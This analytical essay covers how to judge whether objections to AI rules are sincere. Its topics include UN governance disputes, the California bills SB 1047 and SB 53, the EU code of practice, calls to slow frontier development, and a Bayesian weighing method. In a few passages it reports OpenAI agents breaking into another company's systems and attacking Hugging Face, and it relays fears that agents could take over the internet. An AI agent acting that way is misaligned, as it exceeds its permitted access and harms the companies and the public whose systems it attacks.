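Governments don't have to accept an objection just because it is sincere. Deleting a disputed phrase may harm the people it was meant to protect, and it shows other governments that they can get their way by blocking agreement. A state that wants no AI treaty at all could also demand the deletion because it knows the others will refuse. The others can test for this by offering neutral wording that both sides already accept in another agreement and seeing whether the objector then supports the rest of the treaty.

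### Washington's rejection of global governance

At a UN Security Council debate in September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The next day the UN launched the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where every member state has a seat. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, the United States was alone in objecting. Kratsios (2026) went further in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

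He argues that rules have to be local because countries need different things from AI. He also argues that distant bureaucracies would take away national self-determination, and that a focus on speculative risks would protect established companies and shut out developing countries. The administration's position abroad is consistent with its domestic policy. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 that asks developers for voluntary early access to powerful models and expressly rules out compulsory licensing. The United States supported international AI principles and declarations under earlier administrations, including Trump's first, but a new government may honestly change its mind.

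A less flattering explanation is market power. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, so it can shape other countries' choices by selling to them. CSIS notes that a 2025 executive order on exports seeks global adoption of American technology, standards and governance models. A country that adopts all three will live under rules it had no part in writing, which is what Kratsios warned about. He told governments in New Delhi that American companies would build them infrastructure and "it's yours". Yet a few months later, a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to take its Mythos and Fable models offline worldwide (Komaitis 2026, *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva*). Washington acted on cybersecurity fears and was entitled to control its exports, but foreign users had no say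 in the decision.

The United States offers an alternative that includes loans for buying American AI, support for foreign companies that want to work with it, and volunteers to help install it. Buyers can keep data at home and adapt models to local languages, so the offer partly serves national autonomy, but it also sells American products. The countries Kratsios spoke for do not clearly share his view. The General Assembly had approved the dialogue by consensus, though 34 countries later joined the United States in a statement favouring a growth-oriented approach to AI.

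When a government rejects global AI standards outright, payments or extra votes are unlikely to change its mind, but other governments can still find out how far the rejection extends. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that the White House objects to standards that Russia and China could shape. Other governments could propose a narrow agreement on one real-world harm among states that Washington trusts. If Washington joined, its main objection would be to the forum and the rivals in it, whereas a refusal would mean that it objects to binding rules of any kind.

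### China's support for the United Nations

Support for a rule can be as strategic as opposition. In the same Security Council debate, China backed governance through the UN and warned against letting it become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". The grievance is real. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly from the Global South, had no representation in seven major AI governance initiatives. China had also taken a similar line at earlier summits in Britain and France, so it took up the cause before Washington left a gap.

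But the cause serves China's interests. Its delegate condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", a clear reference to American limits on chip exports, and CSIS observes that standards made by consensus would dilute American influence. China also risks little by supporting the dialogue because, as Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out, the dialogue cannot impose binding limits on China or the United States. Meanwhile, China is setting up its own World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026.

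China would have to give something up to uphold its principle if a UN body with broad membership asked to inspect Chinese developers. China refuses to give outsiders access to model weights, which suggests that its support for the principle has limits, although it could be refusing in good faith because it fears leaks. Until someone proposes a UN rule with obligations for China, observers can learn from its speeches which forum it prefers, but not much about what it would accept there.

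Russia's use of the UN raises a similar doubt. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, after the United States and the European Union objected. Russia's deputy ambassador said that supporters wanted a digital future free from dictation by a few countries and corporations. The text left out military AI, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), and Russia opposes binding limits on autonomous weapons elsewhere. But states often keep military subjects in separate forums, so the omission is only weak evidence against Russia. The votes against the draft are also hard to interpret, since the EU supports the UN dialogue and its objection was hardly a rejection of all UN involvement.

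### What developing countries asked for in Geneva

The first session of the Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. Tanner and colleagues report that in consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A reader might suspect that governments were trying to shift the discussion from safety to money.

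Developing countries have good reasons to raise objections about sovereignty and equity. A country without computing power or trained staff cannot test a model and will struggle to enforce a rule about one. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It added that a handful of large economies should not decide the rules alone. According to Richardson's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (2026), African participants complained that visa refusals kept their experts out of international meetings. Host governments can resolve that complaint without spending much.

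The demands also had support outside government. Civil-society groups from the Global South asked for a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European physics laboratory, in a statement that CADE summarises. It would give researchers in developing countries access to publicly funded computing power. The proposal is specific enough for others to estimate its cost, accept it or amend it. Interest in AI was also widespread among governments. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that 128 delegations spoke about AI that September, up from five delegations four years earlier.

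A government with little interest in safety rules could demand computing power in return for its consent and keep raising the amount. Saudi Arabia did something similar in climate negotiations when it tied help for vulnerable countries to compensation for oil exporters. Other governments may only want time. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that technologically capable middle powers such as India, Singapore and South Korea use delay and ambiguity to keep access to both American and Chinese technology. Choosing too early could leave them with the wrong suppliers or incompatible rules. A government in that position may not object to the rule itself, and it might sign once the United States and China had.

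Objections about exclusion are the easiest sovereignty and equity claims about AI to test, because supporters of the inspection rule can deliver most of what the objecting governments want. They could offer a fixed share of time on a public supercomputer, training for local inspectors and seats on the body that runs inspections. Given the missed climate target, they should provide some of the computing time before asking for signatures. A government that accepts the package and signs was objecting to its exclusion, but one that takes the computing time and still rejects inspections has a different objection, which it should have to state.

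### Inspectors in the data centre

Sovereignty objections are most concrete when they concern access to military data centres. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines a possible agreement to ban AI training above a certain size. Each state would have to show its rivals that it had no large stock of unmonitored chips. Barnett expects some states to refuse, because their chips may be in sensitive military sites and because rivals do not trust each other with access.

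An honest government could refuse for those reasons, since its air force may plan operations in the same building. But a government that intended to train a forbidden model would give the same reasons, and a military site would be a good place to train it. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips in advance. An exemption for military sites could then protect the activity the agreement was meant to stop.

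He cites the START nuclear treaties as evidence that distrustful powers can accept intrusive checks. The treaties show that sovereignty does not always rule out inspection, but they don't settle the question for AI. Inspectors can count missiles without learning the plans for using them. A chip looks the same whether it is running a weather forecast or training a banned model, so an inspector may have to see much more to tell which it is doing.

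The delegation can therefore propose a better alternative than refusing. Barnett suggests satellite images, analysis of power supplies and records of chip sales as partial substitutes for entry. These could help establish how many chips a site has, but not what the chips are doing. As a last resort, a state could switch chips off and let inspectors confirm that they have no power. This would reveal nothing about past work, but the state would lose whatever the chips were earning or computing. A government worried only about secrecy should prefer at least one of these methods to a visit, and it should be willing to accept whatever it asks of its rivals.

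If a delegation insists on barring inspectors from military sites, other delegations can ask it to accept a limit on the total electricity those sites may use for AI, which would not require it to reveal what happens inside. A government protecting existing bases could agree to a limit based on their present needs, with a procedure for raising it. If it wants the exemption to cover any data centre it later chooses to call military, it is asking for a way to avoid the rule.

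## Safety arguments in disputes over AI laws

Governments negotiating a treaty may never find out what an objector would have signed. Legislators find out more often, because they can rewrite a rejected bill and see who still opposes it. California did this in 2025, and the result reveals a lot about some of the original bill's opponents but very little about others.

### California's two safety bills

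In 2024 state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest AI models. It covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train (Engadget, *Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*), and some expensive modifications of them. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off models under their direct control. The attorney general could have held developers liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

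OpenAI told Wiener that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the safety of the most advanced models was a matter for the federal government. Investors wanted the state to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development. Critics also said the shutdown requirement was technically infeasible and would hinder open models, which anyone can download. The lawyer Lily Li recalls in IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* that others worried about strict audits and heavy penalties.

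The warning that developers would leave California was weak, because the bill covered any developer doing business in the state, wherever it had its offices. The objection to the shutdown requirement was stronger, because a developer cannot switch off a copy of its model on someone else's computer. Limiting the requirement to models under the developer's direct control resolved much of this objection.

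Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objects that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. It also objects that the bill set strict standards for even the most basic uses of a large model and lacked an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. But Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress.

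Newsom's point about small models was a better reason to add them to SB 1047 than to leave large models unregulated. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the rules had to apply while a developer was building a model, because nobody could enforce limits on its use afterwards.

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the two bills.

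| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down fully | No such duty |
| Before training | Safety and security measures already in place | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest penalty | 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, then 30 per cent for later violations | $1 million per violation |

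Under SB 1047, a developer whose model used $100 million of computing could have faced a penalty of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company it classes as a large developer. Large developers must still publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the law protects employees who report dangers. An earlier draft also required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement shortly before the vote. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* concludes that catching a company that breaks its promises would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up.

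Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047 was that it left out small models. SB 53 also left them out, because it kept the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and reserved its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom signed it anyway, which shows that the size threshold alone had not decided his veto of SB 1047.

Newsom may still have objected in good faith. After the veto he appointed a group of researchers to supply the analysis he had found missing. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener changed his bill to follow their advice more closely, according to Lima-Strong's *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (2025). A governor who only wanted to protect the industry could have vetoed the second bill too. But the late changes favored the companies. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New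 York's to Finish Line* describes intense lobbying and last-minute amendments in both California and New York. The record does not establish whether Newsom wanted a better-founded law or one the companies could accept, and he may have wanted both.

### What the opponents did next

Anthropic behaved most like a principled objector. In July 2024 it offered to support SB 1047 if legislators made specific changes, including removing penalties for developers whose models had not yet caused harm. Legislators made many of these changes in August. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The company endorsed SB 53 the next year, before Newsom signed it. Anthropic gave up little by supporting SB 53, because it already published a safety policy of the kind the law requires, but its conduct in 2024 is good evidence that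 its stated objections were its real ones.

The motives of OpenAI and Meta are harder to judge. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* reports that both lobbied against the second bill. After Newsom signed it, Meta called it a positive step and OpenAI said it was pleased with the path towards harmonisation with federal rules. Neither company could stop the law by then, so welcoming it required no concession.

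OpenAI's later conduct in Washington is more informative. If it thought that safety rules belonged at the federal level, it should have supported a federal law of similar strength. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the company backed the FRONTIER Act in September 2026. This House bill would make the leading developers submit to independent audits, so on audits OpenAI was asking Congress for more than SB 53 required. That fits its original objection, but by then one of its agents had broken into another company's systems, so its view of the danger may have changed since 2024. It also risked little by backing the bill, because the Senate majority leader had said that passing anything soon would be difficult.

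Two technology trade groups, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 1047 and then urged Newsom to veto SB 53, even though legislators had removed the shutdown duty, the audits and the large penalties. That suggests they wanted no state law of this kind, though they may have said so openly. Some of the companies that spoke favorably of SB 53 are members of these groups. A company can protect its reputation by letting its association oppose a bill, but the association also has other members to represent.

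The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected both times that the state was regulating how developers build AI. SB 53 does regulate that, so the objection still applied. The firm's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, added that the law could squeeze out start-ups and entrench the biggest companies. This is less convincing, because few start-ups train models on the scale the law covers, and its heaviest duties fall on the biggest companies. McCune also called for a federal standard. Nobody can tell how sincere that call is until the firm has to respond to a federal bill that regulates development.

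### Europe's code and the missing standards

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The code gives developers a recognised way to comply with duties that the EU AI Act already places on them. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed it.

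Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. If that were its only objection, Meta should have accepted the Act itself, which it still had to obey. But Kaplan also endorsed a call by European companies to delay the Act, and he named no clause whose removal would have changed Meta's mind. This suggests that Meta objected to more than the code's excesses, but it doesn't establish that Meta wanted no rules at all. A company can reasonably decline to sign a voluntary code that its lawyers dislike.

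Elon Musk's company xAI signed the chapter on safety and security and rejected the others, calling the copyright terms an overreach. The company had a commercial reason to avoid copyright duties, but it did not cite that complaint as a reason to reject the safety chapter.

More than forty European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. In November, however, the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, and the EU postponed them in July 2026.

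The EU gave missing standards as a reason, and the standards bodies had in fact missed their deadlines. Without the standards, a maker of hiring software has to work out for itself what the Act means by, say, adequate accuracy, and may find out that it guessed wrong only when a regulator tells it. The companies' stated reason was sound on this point, whatever else they hoped to gain.

The shortage of standards did not justify every requested change to the EU's AI Act. Developers of general-purpose models depended instead on the code of practice, which the Commission also published late, but before their duties took effect. The Act gave these developers another year before the Commission could fine them, and the EU did not postpone their duties. The shortage also did not require a permanent exemption for high-risk systems launched before the new compliance dates.

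A real shortage of standards can also benefit companies that want a delay. Technology companies send experts to the committees that write European standards, so a company that wanted a delay could have slowed the drafting. The missed deadlines don't show whether any did, because writing technical standards for a new law is difficult. To find out, an analyst would need to compare the committees' records with the companies' public demands. A simpler check will be possible once the standards are complete. If a company then finds another reason for delay instead of complying, it will have shown that it wasn't just waiting for the standards.

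Signing a petition for delay is weak evidence of obstruction. Mistral signed one asking for a pause in the rules on general-purpose models and, within days, agreed to the code that put those rules into practice. It seems to have wanted more time but been willing to comply without it.

### The race with China

American opponents of AI rules often say that regulation would let China take the lead. In March 2025 OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. In September 2026 Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee responsible for AI bills, called it "extremely naive" to expect China to copy American restraint, according to White's *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*.

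China has given him some support. After Amodei called for slower AI development that month, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused American companies of fearmongering and gave no sign that China would slow down. But White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, also reports that China's minister of state security has warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party. A government that fears this may have its own reasons to restrain developers.

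*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri identifies three assumptions behind this belief: that a lead gained through deregulation will last, that regulation substantially slows innovation, and that a country ends up safer by racing without safeguards.

Abiri challenges the first assumption with figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Supporters of the race argument can use the same figures, because a country with a narrow lead has less time to spare. How much a rule matters then depends on the kind of delay it causes.

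Suppose American developers are six months ahead. A safety test that delays every new model by two weeks cuts the lead to five and a half months but does not keep shrinking it. A rule that slows American research by 10 per cent shrinks the lead every year. American developers then make 0.9 years of progress for every year that Chinese developers make, so the lead falls by 1.2 months a year and is gone after five years. If the rule halves the speed of American research, the lead is gone after one year. This assumes that Chinese developers can keep up their pace on their own. If they learn much of what they know by copying American models, slower American progress will slow them too.

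SB 53's reporting duties would hardly affect this calculation, so the race argument is a poor objection to them, though a serious one to a long, one-sided slowdown. Abiri answers the claim about lost innovation by pointing to companies that say clear rules make development easier, and to research on environmental law, which has mostly found small effects on competitiveness. That evidence is useful for rules on testing and disclosure but much less relevant to a rule meant to slow developers down.

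His case against the third assumption does not depend on who is ahead. He argues that without safeguards, AI will help adversaries with cyberattacks and propaganda, then make biological weapons easier to build, and eventually tempt governments to deploy systems nobody can control. A lead does not protect a country from its own models if criminals can use them or rivals can steal them. Defenders of the race could reply that they would rather the United States face these dangers with the best AI. The two sides disagree about how much each safeguard reduces the danger and how much time it takes, and repeating a slogan about China does not settle either question.

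Abiri also thinks the argument survives because it serves companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story. That is plausible, but these companies and politicians could also sincerely believe the argument. An analyst can ask whether they would accept a rule that also bound China. Some American officials reject rules for American companies because China would not follow them, but also reject global governance of AI, which might make China follow. Holding both positions leaves little to negotiate. The White House has nonetheless taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so it does not refuse all cooperation.

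Eighteen months after OpenAI warned about China, its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that developers should slow down. The company could point to new facts, including its own agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but China was still at least as strong a competitor as before. Either OpenAI had come to see its models as a greater danger than Chinese competition, or it had never given the race as much weight as it told the government.

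### A call to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking developers to improve their most advanced models more slowly. He argued that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that this could soon advance AI beyond people's ability to understand and control it. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face incident, and feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

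Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

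In a reply reproduced in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026), Altman promised to do the same. Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported the proposal, though Hassabis wanted to revise parts of it. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed independent evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control AI. In July, before the chief executives took up the idea, 1,386 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI research.

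David Sacks, who chairs the president's science and technology council and was the White House's AI adviser until March, wrote that if the companies did not want to build superintelligence, they could simply agree not to. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he accused them of seeking an exemption from antitrust law to "form a cartel", and an approval process that would replace product liability. A few days later he called predictions of human extinction a "hoax". Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that he also suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had left with a public warning. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy".

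Sacks claimed that the fear of AI was a hoax and that Coxon's resignation was part of a campaign, and the evidence is much worse for the first claim. A hoax requires people to spread a fear they do not hold. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. He adds that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Amodei was working on AI risks in 2016, years before he co-founded Anthropic. This is strong evidence that these people believe in the danger, though it does not prove that the danger is as great as they think. Coxon's resignation could have helped a campaign without being part of one. To show that it was part of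 one, Sacks would need evidence of coordination, such as messages about its timing.

Sacks's suspicion of the antitrust request is more reasonable. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was also "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an exemption, since the two together could protect them from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. But Sacks told the companies to agree among themselves while opposing the legal protection they might need to do it. Some antitrust experts think an agreement among competitors to pause development could count as an illegal restriction of output.

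Safety cooperation is somewhat easier to distinguish from collusion if sharing information is treated separately from jointly slowing development. Airlines already share sensitive safety information under existing antitrust law, and OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said he did not expect to need a waiver for similar work on AI. A joint limit on the speed of development is much closer to what cartels do. Congress could leave the law on sharing information as it is and allow a joint slowdown only under a public body's supervision. That supervision should be acceptable to a company that wanted safety, but it would remove the privacy that a company seeking a cartel would want.

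Sacks prefers to rely on product liability to discipline developers. Liability gives them a reason to be careful, but no company can pay for damage greater than its assets, and the hijacking of the internet that Amodei describes could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If Sacks's preference is sincere, he should welcome laws that make it easier to sue developers and require them to insure against large losses. His response to such a bill would be better evidence of his sincerity than his remarks about a hoax.

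### What Anthropic gains, and what it has done

Even critics who believe Amodei is sincere think his plan suits his company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that the concern is genuine but observes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He writes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. This point is weaker than it looks. A company in a Prisoner's Dilemma can want everyone to slow down and still keep racing until the others agree, because it would only lose its lead by stopping alone.

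Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, also believes that safety motivates Amodei, but argues that slower progress would help the leading developers with several business problems that have built up because their models improve so quickly. Since both motives favor a slowdown, observers cannot tell from Amodei's call for one which motive matters more. Anthropic's response to a rule that forced it to choose between them would be better evidence. Amodei has not quite offered to accept such a rule, since he writes that a coordinated slowdown would not require developers to sacrifice commercial advantage.

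Shortly after the essay appeared, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that no company had named a future model it would delay as a result. This was a fair test, and within two weeks OpenAI had partly met it by pausing training and holding back a model. Anthropic's record is mixed. It declined to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the UK AI Security Institute for testing, which is hard to reconcile with a call for outside scrutiny, though it may have had a reason unrelated to safety. By November, it had evaluators working inside the company.

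That month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei said that Anthropic had begun to follow these principles voluntarily. He still opposed a pause, which he considered neither feasible nor desirable.

Other people worried about AI found this too timid. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making advanced AI safe will take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so he wants to pause AI research immediately and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If he is right about the time needed, Amodei is asking for much less than the danger requires. That could reflect a commercial interest in continuing, or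 just greater optimism about the research. Amodei says he would stop if he concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but only Anthropic would make that judgment.

The record is strong enough to reject the claim that Amodei invented the danger to sell a product, but it does not show whether Anthropic would support a law that let its rivals catch up.

### Two opposite charges of capture

Critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to win rules that only they can afford to follow. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, makes this charge when he calls the companies behind the slowdown "a cartel by another name". Critics also make the seemingly contradictory accusation that companies use safety work to avoid binding rules, by persuading governments that voluntary technical measures are enough.

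Yew and Judge (2025) develop the second charge in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describing two ways protective technology can weaken oversight. A company may use encryption or artificial data to argue that privacy law no longer covers what it does. It may also promote its own model evaluations and training methods as the standard of safety, so that regulators end up relying on measures the industry designs and controls. Safety work can displace regulation in these ways even if the techniques work as advertised and the company did not intend that result.

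Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked 17 experts on American AI policy how regulatory capture might happen. The experts worried mainly about missing or weak regulation, or rules that favour some goals over others. This concern is closer to the second charge than to Gomez's. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions governments discuss, came up in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and information management in nine. The media and the prestige that makes officials defer to industry figures each came up in seven.

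These numbers count what a small group of experts had noticed or feared and do not measure how much any channel changed a law. They still help an analyst decide where to look. Lobbyists' visits and letters leave records, as they did in California. Agenda-setting is harder to see because it happens before anyone drafts a bill. When the most discussed proposal for governing AI is an essay by the head of a leading developer, its author has influenced the debate even if the essay is sincere.

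The two charges predict different behaviour. A company that wants to burden its rivals should favour binding rules with high fixed costs and resist exemptions for small developers, while one that wants to avoid oversight should favour voluntary commitments and resist outside enforcement. SB 53 fits the charge of burdening rivals badly, since its heaviest duties apply only to companies with large revenues. It fits the charge of avoiding oversight better, because most of the provisions that legislators removed would have let outsiders check or punish a developer.

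Karpf notes that bank supervisors have power because the law puts them in banks, whereas the embedded evaluators whom Anthropic admits voluntarily have no such backing. If they earn much less than the engineers around them, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company, and if they earn as much, the money may come from people with a stake in the company. He also accuses Amodei of wanting the government to impose Anthropic's existing practices on everyone. A law requiring embedded evaluators would give them the backing they lack, but it would also strengthen that accusation.

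Legislators can resolve this difficulty through the details of the rule. They could have a public agency choose, pay and protect the evaluators, so that no developer could dismiss them, and exempt companies too small to train dangerous models. Anthropic's reaction to the first provision would show how much independence it will accept, and its reaction to the second would show whether it wants to burden smaller rivals. The same draft would also test Gomez, who has a commercial interest too. The FRONTIER Act would impose audits only on the leading developers, so if he still objected to a law that exempted Cohere and kept its competitors from writing the standards, he would need to explain what else was wrong with it.

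## Combining the evidence into a judgement

These checks may give an analyst conflicting evidence. Suppose the delegation in the inspection example gains a lot from a year's delay and hardened its position late in the talks, but then accepted an offer that met its objection. A critic of the delegation will emphasize the first two facts, and a supporter will emphasize the third. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, shows how much each fact should change the analyst's mind.

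### Bayes' rule with odds

The rule is easiest to use with odds. If two out of every five objectors are obstructing, the odds of obstruction are 2 to 3 and the probability is 40 per cent. The analyst multiplies the odds by a number called the likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the party is obstructing, divided by its probability if the party is not. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of obstruction, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

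Many observations have a ratio close to 1. In March 1972, during the talks that produced SALT I, President Nixon's chief negotiator told him that the Soviet delegates were drinking less and keeping more normal hours. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021) uses the conversation to illustrate how hard it can be to say what counts as a signal. The reduced drinking would be evidence of Soviet interest in a treaty only if serious delegates were more likely than stalling ones to cut down. They may be, but a stern new head of delegation would also make delegates drink less.

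The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for diplomats. The analyst starts with odds of 2 to 3. A large gain from delay is three times as common among obstructors as among other objectors, so its likelihood ratio is 3.

Some parties that are not obstructing also harden late, because they include hard bargainers, who often hold out near the end. Suppose 60 per cent of obstructors harden late, compared with 40 per cent of hard bargainers and 20 per cent of principled objectors. If hard bargainers and principled objectors are equally common, 30 per cent of the two groups combined harden late, so the ratio for late hardening is 60 divided by 30, or 2.

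Finally, suppose 20 per cent of obstructors would accept an offer that met their objection, compared with 80 per cent of other objectors. The ratio for acceptance is then 1/4.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of obstruction | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| Large gain from delay | 3 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Late hardening | 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Accepted an offer that met the objection | 1/4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

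Laboratory results slightly support the last ratio. In the experiments by Glozman and colleagues and by Kang, insincere negotiators reached agreement about a quarter as often as sincere ones. But neither experiment involved an offer designed to meet a stated objection, so the match may be a coincidence.

The two experiments differ much more in how strongly a failure to agree indicates insincerity. Failure was about eight times as common among false negotiators in the first experiment, but only about twice as common among insincere buyers in the second, because many sincere buyers also failed to agree. An analyst therefore needs separate estimates for acceptance and refusal.

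### Counting one fact twice

The two signs of obstruction may have a single cause. Suppose the delegation's country is about to release a new AI model. The release date explains why the country gains from delay, and it may also explain why the delegation became tougher as the date approached. If the tougher stance adds no evidence beyond the gain from delay, its likelihood ratio is 1. The odds of obstruction are then 2/3 × 3 × 1/4 = 1/2, and the probability is 33 per cent instead of 50.

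The overlap is usually only partial. Among parties that gain equally from delay, the analyst should compare how often obstructors and others harden their positions late. If obstructors do so 1.5 times as often, the probability of obstruction is 43 per cent.

The starting odds can conceal the same mistake. If the analyst chose 2 to 3 partly because governments with new models tend to stall, the estimate already reflects the gain from delay. Ideally the starting odds would come from a record of similar objections and their outcomes, but such records are rare and motives often stay hidden. The analyst can at least try several starting points. The three ratios multiply to 1.5, which raises an initial estimate of 20 per cent to only 27 and one of 60 per cent to 69, so people who started with those estimates would still disagree.

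The absence of a sign is also evidence. With the figures above, 40 per cent of obstructors and 70 per cent of other parties do not harden late, so not hardening late has a ratio of 0.57. If an analyst looks for three independent signs, each as common in both groups as late hardening, and finds only one, the combined ratio is 2 × 0.57 × 0.57, or about 0.65, which slightly favours good faith. An analyst who records only the sign that appeared will instead double the odds of obstruction.

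### How sure is sure enough

Suppose the delegation says it needs six months to fit out the guarded room it has accepted. The other governments can treat it as sincere and wait, or treat it as an obstructor and go ahead with the original draft. The right choice depends on how likely obstruction is and how much harm each mistake would do.

Let overriding a sound objection cost 6 and indulging an obstructor cost 4. If *p* is the probability of obstruction, going ahead has an expected cost of 6(1 − *p*), and waiting has an expected cost of 4*p*. Going ahead is better when

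4*p* > 6(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 6/(6 + 4) = 60 per cent.

At 50 per cent, the expected loss would be 3 from going ahead and 2 from waiting, so the governments should wait. They should also wait at 33 per cent, so they don't need to settle whether the two signs of obstruction were really one.

The governments' decision depends much more on the ratio for acceptance, which is how often obstructors accept such offers relative to sincere parties. Before the delegation accepted, the odds of obstruction were 4 to 1. The threshold of 60 per cent corresponds to odds of 3 to 2, so acceptance brings the estimate below it only if the ratio is less than 3/8. If obstructors accept half as often as sincere parties do, the probability of obstruction is still 67 per cent and the governments should go ahead.

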